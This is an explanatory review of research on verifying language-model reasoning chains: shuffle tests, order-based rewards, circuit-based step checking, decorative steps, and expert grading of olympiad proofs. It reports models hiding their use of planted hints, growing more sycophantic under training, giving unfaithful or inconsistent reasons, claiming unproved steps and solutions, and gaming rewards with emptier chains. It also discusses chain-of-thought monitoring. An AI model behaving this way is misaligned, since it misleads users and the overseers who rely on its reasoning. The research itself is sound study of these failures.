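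Random errors may do little harm because they are spread evenly across the wrong digits. If 70% of digits are redrawn at random from 0 to 9, 30% stay untouched and another 7% come out right by chance. The right digit therefore appears 37% of the time and each wrong one 7%, so a model that learns which digit usually comes next can still learn the right arithmetic. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the chains contain no arithmetic to learn. If this explanation is right, errors that consistently replaced the right digit with the same wrong one should do more damage, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

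Shuffling a chain's steps removes information about their order that averaging over thousands of chains can't restore. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct split each chain wherever the reasoning backtracked, checked earlier work or changed direction, so a single "step" could be a whole attempt at the problem. A model trained on the shuffled steps began more than 92% of its responses with words like "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though it had nothing yet to reconsider. It also referred to cases and calculations it never introduced.

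Li and colleagues sum this up in their subtitle by saying that structure matters, not content. That is a reasonable summary of what made these chains useful as training data, but it doesn't establish whether a particular chain is valid, because a reader with one chain has no other examples to average out its errors. Randomizing 70% of the digits in the 147 chain would make it useless as a solution but leave its sequence of step types unchanged.

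### Reading a shuffled chain

Order matters much less when a model only has to read a chain and give its answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three open models solve problems in the usual way. They then shuffled the lines of each finished chain, gave it back to the model that had written it, and added words such as "Thus, the answer is" to force an immediate answer. The table shows accuracy before and after shuffling.

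| Model | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | CodeElo (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% → 78.0% | 58.1% → 55.6% | 55.9% → 46.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% → 90.9% | 71.2% → 71.2% | 50.2% → 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 88.7% → 89.7% | 78.8% → 78.8% | 63.5% → 61.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the loss as under half a point, which is right for AIME but not for programming, where it ranged from 2.5 to 9.6 points. Chains about programming often contain drafts of code, which shuffling the lines probably ruins. The models were clearly using the chain on AIME, because without it, and with the same forced ending, two of them got nothing right and GPT-OSS-120B got 4%.

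An obvious explanation is that the model only has to find the answer in the chain. One of Chen and colleagues' sample chains states its answer, 70, seven times. To test this explanation, they masked every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS-120B's AIME chains. In other runs, they masked all the letters, leaving digits and symbols, or omitted the question.

| What was missing | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
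|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Answer | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| Letters | 96.0% | 90.6% |
| Answer and letters | 68.1% | 51.8% |
| Letters and question | 92.8% | 54.0% |
| Answer, letters and question | 18.8% | 3.6% |

Masking the answer lowered scores by 18 points, so the models' success depended partly on the stated answer. Shuffling the masked chains lowered scores by only two more points, so the stated answer doesn't explain why shuffling did so little harm. In many cases, one remaining line may have been enough to recover the answer. A model given "21 + 49 =" followed by a mask can do the addition itself, wherever that line appears.

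The lower rows suggest another reason. The words in a line and the question above it usually show where the line belongs, so a reader can often do without the original order. Order matters much more without those cues, as shuffling lowers the score by 16 points when the answer and the letters are both missing, and by 39 when the letters and the question are missing.

The training and reading results are therefore compatible. A model writing a chain must produce each step from the earlier ones, and it learns what should come next from the order of its training examples, whereas a model reading a finished chain already has every intermediate result. The experiments also differed in what they shuffled, since Li and colleagues moved whole attempts at a problem and Chen and colleagues moved single lines.

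Neither experiment had a model judge whether the reasoning was valid. If the lines of the 105 chain come in the order 98 + 7 = 105, 5 + 9 = 14, 7 × 14 = 98, a reader can still identify 105 as the answer because it is the only result that no other line uses, but that answer is still wrong. On AIME, OLMo gave a wrong answer for 22% of chains both before and after shuffling.

### Arguments with several valid orders

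A shuffle can also leave an argument valid. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce such shuffles as extra training data for logic problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each problem and listed the earlier steps that each step used. A program then built a reasoning graph from those lists and generated other orders in which every step still came after the steps it needed.

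This worked for about 60% of the training problems in each of three datasets. He and colleagues measure how much freedom a solution allows by dividing the number of valid orders by the number of possible orders. The shopping bill with four item costs and a total has 24 valid orders out of 120, or 0.2. The 147 chain has one valid order out of six, or 0.17, if each line must come after the lines that produce the numbers it uses.

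Scores varied widely between datasets. In FOLIO, half of the solutions scored below 0.1, meaning that their order was nearly fixed. In RuleTaker, 44% scored above 0.9, meaning that almost any order would work. He et al. suspect that some of these high scores reflect poor solutions by GPT-4o-mini rather than independent steps, and an ordering statistic could not distinguish the two.

Shuffles that ignored the graph made worse training data. On FOLIO problems with the premises in random order, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 76.9% right after training on valid reorderings and 69.2% after training on arbitrary ones. In the same comparison, arbitrary reorderings lowered Llama-2-13B's score by 4.7 points and raised Mistral-7B's slightly. The losses were mostly smaller on the other two datasets, where more orders are valid. Training seems to suffer when a step comes before something it depends on, and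 reordering doesn't always cause that.

### Measuring how far a shuffle goes

A program needs some way of deciding whether it has shuffled a chain enough. The usual measure is Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which looks at every pair of steps and checks whether the shuffle has kept their relative order. If C pairs keep their order, D pairs are reversed and the chain has t steps, then

τ = (C − D) / (t(t − 1)/2).

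Four steps make six pairs. Suppose a shuffle puts them in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. Three pairs (3–4, 1–4 and 1–2) are still in their original order and three (3–1, 3–2 and 4–2) are reversed, so τ = (3 − 3)/6 = 0. Swapping only the first two steps reverses one pair and gives τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The original order has τ = 1, and a complete reversal has τ = −1.

*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to build a training reward. Its program treats each line of a chain as a step and draws random shuffles until it has two with τ of at most 0.3. For a four-step chain, 15 of the 24 possible orders qualify. The program skips chains with fewer than four steps.

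A copy of the model from before training then reads the chain in its original order and in both shuffled orders, and the program records how likely the copy finds the chain's final answer each time. The score is the log-probability of the answer after the original chain, minus the average log-probability after the two shuffles. (For an answer of several tokens, the program averages over them.) Suppose the chain ends in 147, and the copy gives that answer a probability of 0.90 after the original and 0.60 and 0.45 after the shuffles. The score is

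ln 0.90 − ½(ln 0.60 + ln 0.45) = 0.55.

A high score means the answer depends on the order of the steps. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the chain helped cause the answer, so the score measures faithfulness more than validity. Earlier scores of this kind come from deleting steps or inserting mistakes, and Yu and colleagues object that those changes also remove or add information.

A low τ doesn't guarantee that a shuffle has damaged the argument. With the shopping bill, reversing the four items but leaving the total at the end gives τ = −0.2, so the program would accept this order as a shuffle even though the solution is still valid. Swapping the total with the last item makes the order invalid, but τ is 0.8 and the program would reject it. Of the 91 orders that qualify for this bill, nine are valid. A chain can therefore get a low score because its steps are independent.

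### What the CRoS reward achieved

Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,000 logic problems and number puzzles with known answers. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one nothing, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. They then ranked the right answers to each problem by order score and added or subtracted up to 0.3 points according to rank.

On 500 problems from five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, the trained model got 46.8% right, compared with 41.8% for a model rewarded only for right answers and 37.0% for the untrained model. With 2,500 problems, the advantage over rewarding only answers shrank to 1.3 points (44.9% compared with 43.6%). For the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, the advantage was two points on 500 problems.

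Yu and colleagues also report better reasoning. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether each chain was correct, and counted the responses in which both the answer and the chain passed. On a single attempt, 19.4% passed on both counts with the order reward and 18.8% with the answer reward alone. But the order reward also produced more right answers, 45.8% against 44.2%. Among responses with right answers, the share whose chains also passed was therefore about 42% with either reward, the same as for the untrained model. At 12 billion parameters, this share improved from 46% to 51%.

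The effect on faithfulness was clearer. Yu and colleagues added misleading hints to questions the model could answer correctly and looked at the cases where it switched to the hinted answer. With the order reward, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought in 34.0% of these cases, compared with 18.8% with the answer reward alone.

### Dependence on order in a wrong chain

The same training made the model more likely to adopt an answer suggested by a hint. Its score for this tendency, called sycophancy, was 0.218, compared with 0.139 for the model rewarded only for right answers. It was also less likely to decline questions it should not answer.

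A model can be more open about its reasoning and still give a wrong answer. In one example, the model is asked for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips and is given a hint that the answer is 0.24609375. It correctly calculates 0.234375, notes that the hint is different, and then answers 0.24609375. The chain is still useful because it lets a reader see why the answer is wrong.

The score measures how much the order of a chain's steps supports the chain's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. For example, the two arithmetic chains could end with a fourth line, "The answer is 105" and "The answer is 147" respectively. If the copy of the model gives 105 the probabilities 0.90, 0.60 and 0.45, the wrong chain also scores 0.55. Yu and colleagues avoid rewarding such chains by giving the bonus only when the answer matches the label. This requires an answer key, and the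 study does not test whether the score can be used to separate right chains from wrong ones.

The order score may also be sensitive to more than order. Yu and colleagues inserted a sentence that reveals the answer at different points in a chain. The order score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, while a score based on inserted mistakes ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They call the order score stable, but the two scores have different scales, and the order score varied more in relative terms, by about 70% compared with 50%.

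### Training against a score

Training a model on a score can make the score less useful as a check, because the model may learn to raise it in ways unrelated to reasoning. Yu and colleagues saw this with two rival rewards based on how much the answer changes when the chain is cut short. Models trained on these rewards wrote chains averaging 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for the answer reward alone. Only 27% and 30% of the chains explicitly derived their answer. If a chain contains little and the answer is close to a guess, cutting the chain short will often change the answer, so an emptier chain could earn a higher reward.

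The reward based on inserted mistakes had a different side effect. A model that corrects an inserted mistake keeps its original answer, so it receives a lower reward. After training on this reward, 12% of chains contained words such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18% after training on the answer reward alone. On one number puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

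The order reward caused neither problem. Its chains averaged 1,762 tokens, and 74% derived their answer explicitly. But it was only a modest bonus added to a reward for correct answers, and training lasted 300 steps. When Yu and colleagues gave it more weight and used the raw score instead of the rank, average accuracy across five difficulty levels fell to 34.5%, below the 38.0% for the answer reward alone. They attribute the drop to the raw score's scale, which varies from question to question.

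Stronger pressure could plausibly teach a model to write chains that stop making sense when shuffled. Instead of equations such as 5 + 9 = 14 and 14 + 7 = 21, it could write "Add 5 and 9", "Add 7 to that" and "Multiply that by 7". These lines depend heavily on their order, because "that" means the result of the previous line. They are no more valid than the equations and are harder to check. A chain that multiplied at the wrong step would depend on its order just as much. After such training, anyone using the score as a filter would have to reset its threshold with newly graded chains.

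### The shuffle test for ordinary text

Barzilay and Lapata (2008) worked on a similar problem, measuring coherence in ordinary text, in *Modeling Local Coherence*. They recorded how mentions of people and things appear and disappear from one sentence to the next, and used the resulting sequences to rank texts. This resembles counting the transitions between types of step. In one of their tasks, later known as the shuffle test, a program has to tell an original document from a copy with its sentences in random order.

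Programs became very good at telling original texts from shuffled ones. *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models* (2020) reports accuracy of up to 97.1% on *Wall Street Journal* articles. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021), Laban, Dai and colleagues reached 97.8% by training a standard language model, RoBERTa-large, on the test for about ten minutes. They doubted that the model had learned much about coherence in that time and thought it had more likely learned to recognise signs of shuffling.

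*Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2020) had already given evidence for that doubt. It compared how well coherence models did on sentence-ordering tasks with how well they did on practical ones, such as judging the coherence of machine translations and summaries, and found only a weak correlation. Few bad summaries are good summaries with their sentences reordered, and likewise few wrong chains of thought are correct ones with their steps shuffled. A perfect shuffle detector would accept the 105 chain because its lines are in the order the model wrote them.

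Laban and colleagues proposed testing only models that had never trained on shuffled text, and moving blocks of several sentences at a time. GPT-2 medium, an early language model, distinguished the original text from a shuffled version 94.5% of the time when single sentences were moved, but 77.9% when blocks of five were moved. On stories from Reddit, its accuracy with the larger blocks was 53.8%, barely better than guessing. People, tested on newspaper articles, still got 94% right.

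Moving blocks of five sentences in a 20-sentence text leaves 16 of the 19 pairs of neighbouring sentences intact, so a model that relies mainly on those pairs detects little change. A single invalid step in a reasoning chain can be even harder for it to detect. Benchmarks that plant errors in individual steps are therefore closer to the task of checking a chain than shuffled text is.

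## Evidence from inside the model

Someone with access to a model's weights can examine the computation behind each step as well as its text. That might help with the 105 chain, which reads well because the error lies in the model's choice of operation. Zhao and colleagues, who recorded that chain, built a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) to test whether wrong steps leave a recognisable trace in the computation. CRV needs orders of magnitude more computing power than methods that use only text or hidden states, so they present it as a research instrument rather than a practical checker.

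### How CRV judges a step

Zhao and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token. The numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret directly, so the researchers trained a substitute for each one, called a transcoder. It is trained to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input using 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active at any token. Because so few are active at once, some features correspond to something recognisable, such as multiplication. In the modified model, transcoders replace the MLPs.

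The second stage traces what influenced each step. At the last token of a step, a program starts from the model's most likely next tokens and works backwards to the features that influenced them, then to the features that influenced those, and finally to the words of the prompt and the chain so far. This produces an attribution graph, in which the nodes are tokens and features and the arrows are weighted by influence. Unlike a reasoning graph drawn from the text, an attribution graph approximates the model's computation.

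The third stage keeps the parts of the graph that account for about 80% of the influence and turns them into a fixed list of numbers. Some describe the graph as a whole, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Others describe how active and influential individual nodes are and which layers the features are in. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as how densely connected it is and how short the path is from prompt to output.

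In the last stage, a classifier learns from labelled steps which of these numbers are associated with errors. Making the labels required correct answers, because a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, was given the correct final answer when it judged each step. For arithmetic and Boolean expressions (which combine "true" and "false" using "and", "or" and "not"), a program also checked each step. The program had the model write out the simplified expression after the step, then compared its value with that of the original. After 7 × 14 = 98, for example, the simplified expression is 98 + 7, which equals 105. The original expression equals 147, so the step is wrong.

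Zhao and colleagues kept only the arithmetic and Boolean steps that both methods agreed on, and discarded everything after the first error in a chain. On GSM8K they used only the judge. Someone without an answer key could run the finished classifier on new chains from the same model, but could not have built it this way.

### How well it finds wrong steps

The table compares CRV's AUROC with that of the best baselines. The last column gives the share of correct steps that CRV flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of incorrect ones.

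| Steps | Share wrong | CRV | Best baseline using output probabilities | Best baseline using hidden states | Right steps flagged by CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 37.1% |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 53.6% | 79.2% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 56.5% | 79.6% |

CRV beat every baseline on all three datasets, but the hidden-state baselines were weak. Classifiers trained on a step's average hidden state scored between 53% and 56%. On Boolean expressions and GSM8K, they did best with layer 0, which represents the tokens before the model has processed them, so they had apparently learned little about the model's computation.

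Other methods that use a model's internal state also struggle to locate errors. Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, tested four of them on *ProcessBench* solutions by seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters, in which human experts had marked any first wrong step. The score balances the share of correct solutions in which the method flags no step against the share of wrong solutions in which the first step it flags is the first error. The methods scored 0.18 to 0.33, or 0.19 to 0.35 after adding a measure of how the model's attention is connected. A method that cleared half of the correct solutions and located the first error in 27% of the wrong ones would score 0.35.

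When errors are rare, even a check with a fairly good AUROC can raise many false alarms. On the Boolean task, 10,000 steps contain about 20 errors. The threshold that catches 95% of errors flags 19 of them, along with 79% of the 9,980 right steps, or about 7,900. Only 0.24% of the flagged steps are wrong, hardly more than the 0.2% among all steps. Passing the check is more informative than failing it, because the roughly 2,080 steps that pass contain only one error, but most right steps don't pass.

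On arithmetic, the same calculation gives 114 of 120 errors caught and about 3,660 false alarms. About 3% of the flagged steps are wrong.

### Transfer to other problems

A classifier trained on one kind of problem did poorly on the others. The table gives AUROC for each combination.

| Trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on Boolean | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 61.6% | 57.0% |
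| Boolean | 69.6% | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| GSM8K | 55.1% | 45.8% | 70.2% |
| All three | 90.5% | 65.2% | 70.6% |

After training on arithmetic, CRV scored 57.0% on GSM8K, below the 62.6% of the best baseline, which needs no training. After training on Boolean expressions, it scored 44.4%, which is worse than chance. It tended to rate correct steps as more suspicious than incorrect ones, and a user without labels would have no way of noticing this.

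Training on all three sets restored CRV's results on arithmetic and GSM8K, but its result on Boolean expressions recovered only to 65.2%. The recovery doesn't show how CRV would do on a new kind of problem, because the classifier was trained on labelled steps from every kind of problem in the test.

### What distinguishes a wrong step

The shape of the attribution graph contributed least to CRV's success. On arithmetic, removing the measures of shape lowered AUROC from 92.5% to 90.9%, compared with 89.6% for removing the whole-graph measures and 88.3% for removing the measures of node activity and influence. The three groups probably overlap, so shape alone might be more informative than the 1.6-point loss suggests. Still, which features are active, and how strongly, seems to matter more than how they connect.

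Zhao and colleagues also compressed each step's numbers into two dimensions and plotted them. The wrong steps formed a dense group within the range of the right ones, which suggests that many errors are "near misses" that closely resemble valid computations. This helps explain the false alarms, since a boundary drawn around nearly all the wrong steps also includes the right steps that look like them.

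Correct steps also filled a region of the plot that contained no wrong steps. A filter could in principle accept any step in that region. But wrong steps are much rarer, so some of the region may lack them by chance.

### Repairing the 105 chain

CRV flagged 7 × 14 = 98 as wrong. The measurements that most influenced this classification were traced to an unusually active feature in the model's last layer, one associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues reran the model up to the error and held this feature at zero, the model added instead and reached 147.

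In a second case, the researchers strengthened a feature instead. The model was evaluating −(5 + (4 × 9)) and correctly got 41 inside the parentheses, but then wrote −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, it wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

Each repair shows that a feature influenced what the model wrote in that case, but it is weaker evidence about why the model went wrong. Addition is the only other operation in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), so suppressing the multiplication feature should make addition more likely whatever caused the mistake. A stronger test would repeat the repair on many errors, suppress unrelated features for comparison, and suppress the same feature where multiplying is correct, as in 7 × (5 + 9) + 7. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept rather than a general solution.

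### Steps that barely affect the answer

A step can be correct without contributing to the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a test for this that cuts the chain after each sentence and has the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing well before the end of the chain, the later sentences may only justify a conclusion the model had already reached.

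Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested individual reasoning steps in eleven open models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. (This Zhao did not work on CRV or the entropy study.) They slightly change the numbers in a step, make the model answer immediately, and record how much the probability of its original answer changes. They first do this with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the answer depends on the step. They then repeat it with the numbers in the earlier steps also changed, to see whether the step can lead to the answer without their support. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes in probability.

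Suppose that changing the step 14 + 7 = 21 lowers the probability of 147 from 0.60 to 0.20 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.40 + 0.20) = 0.30. Steps that score 0.005 or less count as decorative, meaning they look useful but have almost no effect.

On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks, in which the model appeared to verify its work and then did not use the result.

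Deleting steps gave consistent results. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. They also trained Nemotron3-nano-30B on chains without the lowest-scoring half. Its MATH solutions shrank from 732 tokens to 488, while accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is 67% of 732, so the reduction is a third.)

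An early calculation could score near zero even if later steps depend on it, so a low score does not always mean that a step is padding. The model has to answer straight after the step, and early in a long solution it may give its eventual answer a tiny probability whether or not the step is intact. Later steps did score higher on average.

The score also measures only the size of a step's effect, not its direction or whether the step is valid. For example, 7 × 14 = 98 would score high if the model relied on it to reach 105.

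### Text written after the answer is settled

If a model settles on an answer before its chain of thought states it, that is another sign that the text may not drive the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this in nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks that include mathematics, logic, planning and science. They used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from partway through the model directly into probabilities for the next token, skipping the remaining layers. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer had a probability above 0.3 at the end of a step, then checked whether the text had already stated it.

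The readout and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 92% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge-heavy questions, to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the readout barely changed during the step. Li, Yang and colleagues interpret these steps as reasoning-like text that the model writes after it has settled on an answer.

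Two experiments support this interpretation. Cutting chains at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting them at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

The 58% figure may still overstate how often models settle early. The study used a separate test for early commitment, which required the readout to settle on the answer at least two steps before the text stated it. Of the cases where the readout barely changed, 85% did not meet this test.

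This method would not expose a confident mistake, because it tracks only the correct answer. If the correct answer is 147 but a model is certain of 105, the readout for 147 stays low and the text never mentions 147, so the readout and the text agree at every step. The method also needs an answer key, and reading the text alone was a poor substitute. Three language models that judged the mismatches from the text alone mostly agreed with one another, but they put 82% of the cases they inspected in a different category from the readout's.

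### How important a step looks

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can tell which steps matter. They had Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters solve 180 mathematics problems ten times each. After every step, they had the model finish the solution 50 times and measured the share of those attempts that reached its original answer. A step's importance is how much it changes that share.

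In one chain, two steps raised the possibility of an earlier mistake in nearly the same words. One had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error in the position of a point and increased the share of completions that reached the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Steps that clearly changed the share by more than 10 percentage points were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps written by the 1.7-billion-parameter model with its thinking mode off. Du and colleagues asked Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters to find these steps from the text. They scored each model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the model ranks the important steps first.

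Guessing would score about 0.02. Because a step's importance is estimated from fifty completions, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of what was achievable. Models trained for the task reached 0.28–0.30 on chains with wrong answers, but only 0.065–0.10 on chains with right ones. Du and colleagues suggest that chains with wrong answers may be easier partly because they often end with an abrupt answer, which is easy to spot.

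The other 98.2% of steps are not necessarily decorative. If a model always solves 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) correctly, writing 5 + 9 = 14 cannot raise its chance of reaching 147, so the step has no importance by this measure. Changing the step to 5 + 9 = 15 could still change the answer, and the step would then have a high True-Thinking Score.

### The dispute over chains as explanations

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that a chain should not count as an explanation of a model's behaviour without further evidence. They cite experiments in which researchers put a suggested answer into the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also describe models silently correcting their errors. In one example, a model writes that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16, then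 uses the correct value, 13, to calculate the perimeter.

Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 do so. The researchers recommend causal tests, such as changing the model's internal activations to see whether the stated reasons affect the answer.

Models can also give misleading reasons without any planted suggestion. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash said that the Ajay River in India was not south of a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing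 that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each chain looks plausible alone, so a reader would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two.

Most of the chains were faithful by this test. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. All three are older models. The test catches only systematic contradictions, so a model could pass it even if its stated reasons had no effect on its answers.

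The case for reading chains is that they reveal something useful even if they leave much out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that chains offer a rare chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. They acknowledge that some misbehaviour will escape notice, as with every other known method of oversight, and recommend monitoring chains alongside other safeguards. Du and colleagues cite findings that chains tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem.

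That condition may hold less often in future. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The critics have the stronger case if an explanation has to describe the computation that the model ran, because a chain can pass every check of its text without describing that computation. For a self-contained arithmetic problem, though, a valid chain still proves its answer, even if the model only remembered the answer. In that case, the chain can't show whether the model could solve the same problem with different numbers.

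Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains are better for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for certifying that it is correct. One of their examples uses a problem from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. The task is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, tested one set of numbers that failed for n = 2, and then wrote that careful examination ruled out every larger n. Its answer, n = 1, was correct, but its chain contained no such examination. When the researchers gave the model that step in a separate conversation, it classified the deduction as invalid.

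## What expert graders find in chains that look right

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Putnam solution would get full credit from anyone who marked only the answer. A grader has to read the steps to notice the missing examination. In 2025, several groups recruited former olympiad contestants and mathematicians to read large numbers of solutions this way.

### Proofs marked by hand

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), whose six problems require full proofs. Each model tried each problem four times, for 264 solutions in total. Each of the four graders had been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. For each problem, two of them independently marked every solution out of 7 points, giving partial credit for real progress.

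The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models' output nearly always included a claim to have solved it.

A larger study found the same overconfidence. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges with similar backgrounds grade 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. A proof counted as correct if it was worth at least 5 points out of 7, so it could contain a small slip or omit an easily proved case, but it could not dismiss a hard step as trivial. The judges marked 43% of the proofs correct. The researchers analysed more than 1,700 of the incorrect proofs and found only 114 in which the model admitted it could not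 solve the problem. All but five of those were by o3.

These scores are out of date for the strongest models. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) grades models' proofs of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, giving 7 points only for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step is unproved. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems under this rule. A different frontier model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The weaker models in the test never solved Problem 3 in 18 runs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open system that writes its proofs in ordinary language scored 30 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. A fluent olympiad proof from a leading model is therefore much more likely to be right than in 2025.

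### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Many proof problems have no final answer, so these scores can't show how often a right answer comes with bad reasoning. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) measured this on problems shortlisted for the IMO between 2009 and 2023. Seven evaluators, who were olympiad medallists or had doctoral training in a relevant field, graded solutions by five models. They called a solution correct if it addressed the whole problem without significant errors.

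*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 new problems by olympiad medallists. Each problem asks for the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, so the answer is easy to check. Four language-model judges examined the steps, one each for conclusions drawn from examples, logical gaps, rounding and miscalculation. On 80 solutions labelled by humans, three of the judges matched the labels 91–96% of the time, but the miscalculation judge matched only 71% of the time.

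| Study and model | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, o1 | 30.8% | 3.9% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, o3-mini | 48.3% | 6.9% |
| Sheng and colleagues, Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| Sheng and colleagues, o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| Sheng and colleagues, o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| Sheng and colleagues, o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

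Some of these percentages are based on very few solutions. The figures for o1 in *Brains vs. Bytes* are consistent with eight right answers, only one of which had a correct solution. Those for o3-mini are consistent with fourteen right answers, two of which had correct solutions. In the IneqMath test, models could write at most 10,000 tokens, which lowered some of their scores. With a higher limit, o3's score for fully sound solutions levelled off at around 31%.

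The gap was much smaller in the *Open Proof Corpus*. On 112 problems from answer-only contests such as AIME 2025, requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two models were about equally good at getting the answer. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

Part of the difference probably comes from how easy the answers are to guess. In a symmetric inequality, setting all the variables equal often gives the best constant without a proof. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which is hard to reach without a mostly correct derivation. The grading standards also differ. One flagged flaw fails an IneqMath solution, while the *Open Proof Corpus* allows minor ones. Among models of the same period, the probability that a right answer came with valid reasoning therefore ranged from zero to about 90%, and agreement between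 answers can't measure that probability.

### How far graders agree

Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the *Open Proof Corpus* and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues solve 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p² to infer that each judge errs 5% of the time. This formula assumes that the judges err independently, and it has the weakness described earlier. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and both could miss a subtle one, so the true error rate is probably somewhat higher than 5%.

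Graders agree less often on a finer scale. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs to make 48 flawed USAMO solutions. Two experts marked the solutions out of 7. Their marks were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point for 85%. The experts still agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models tested agreed with expert marks.

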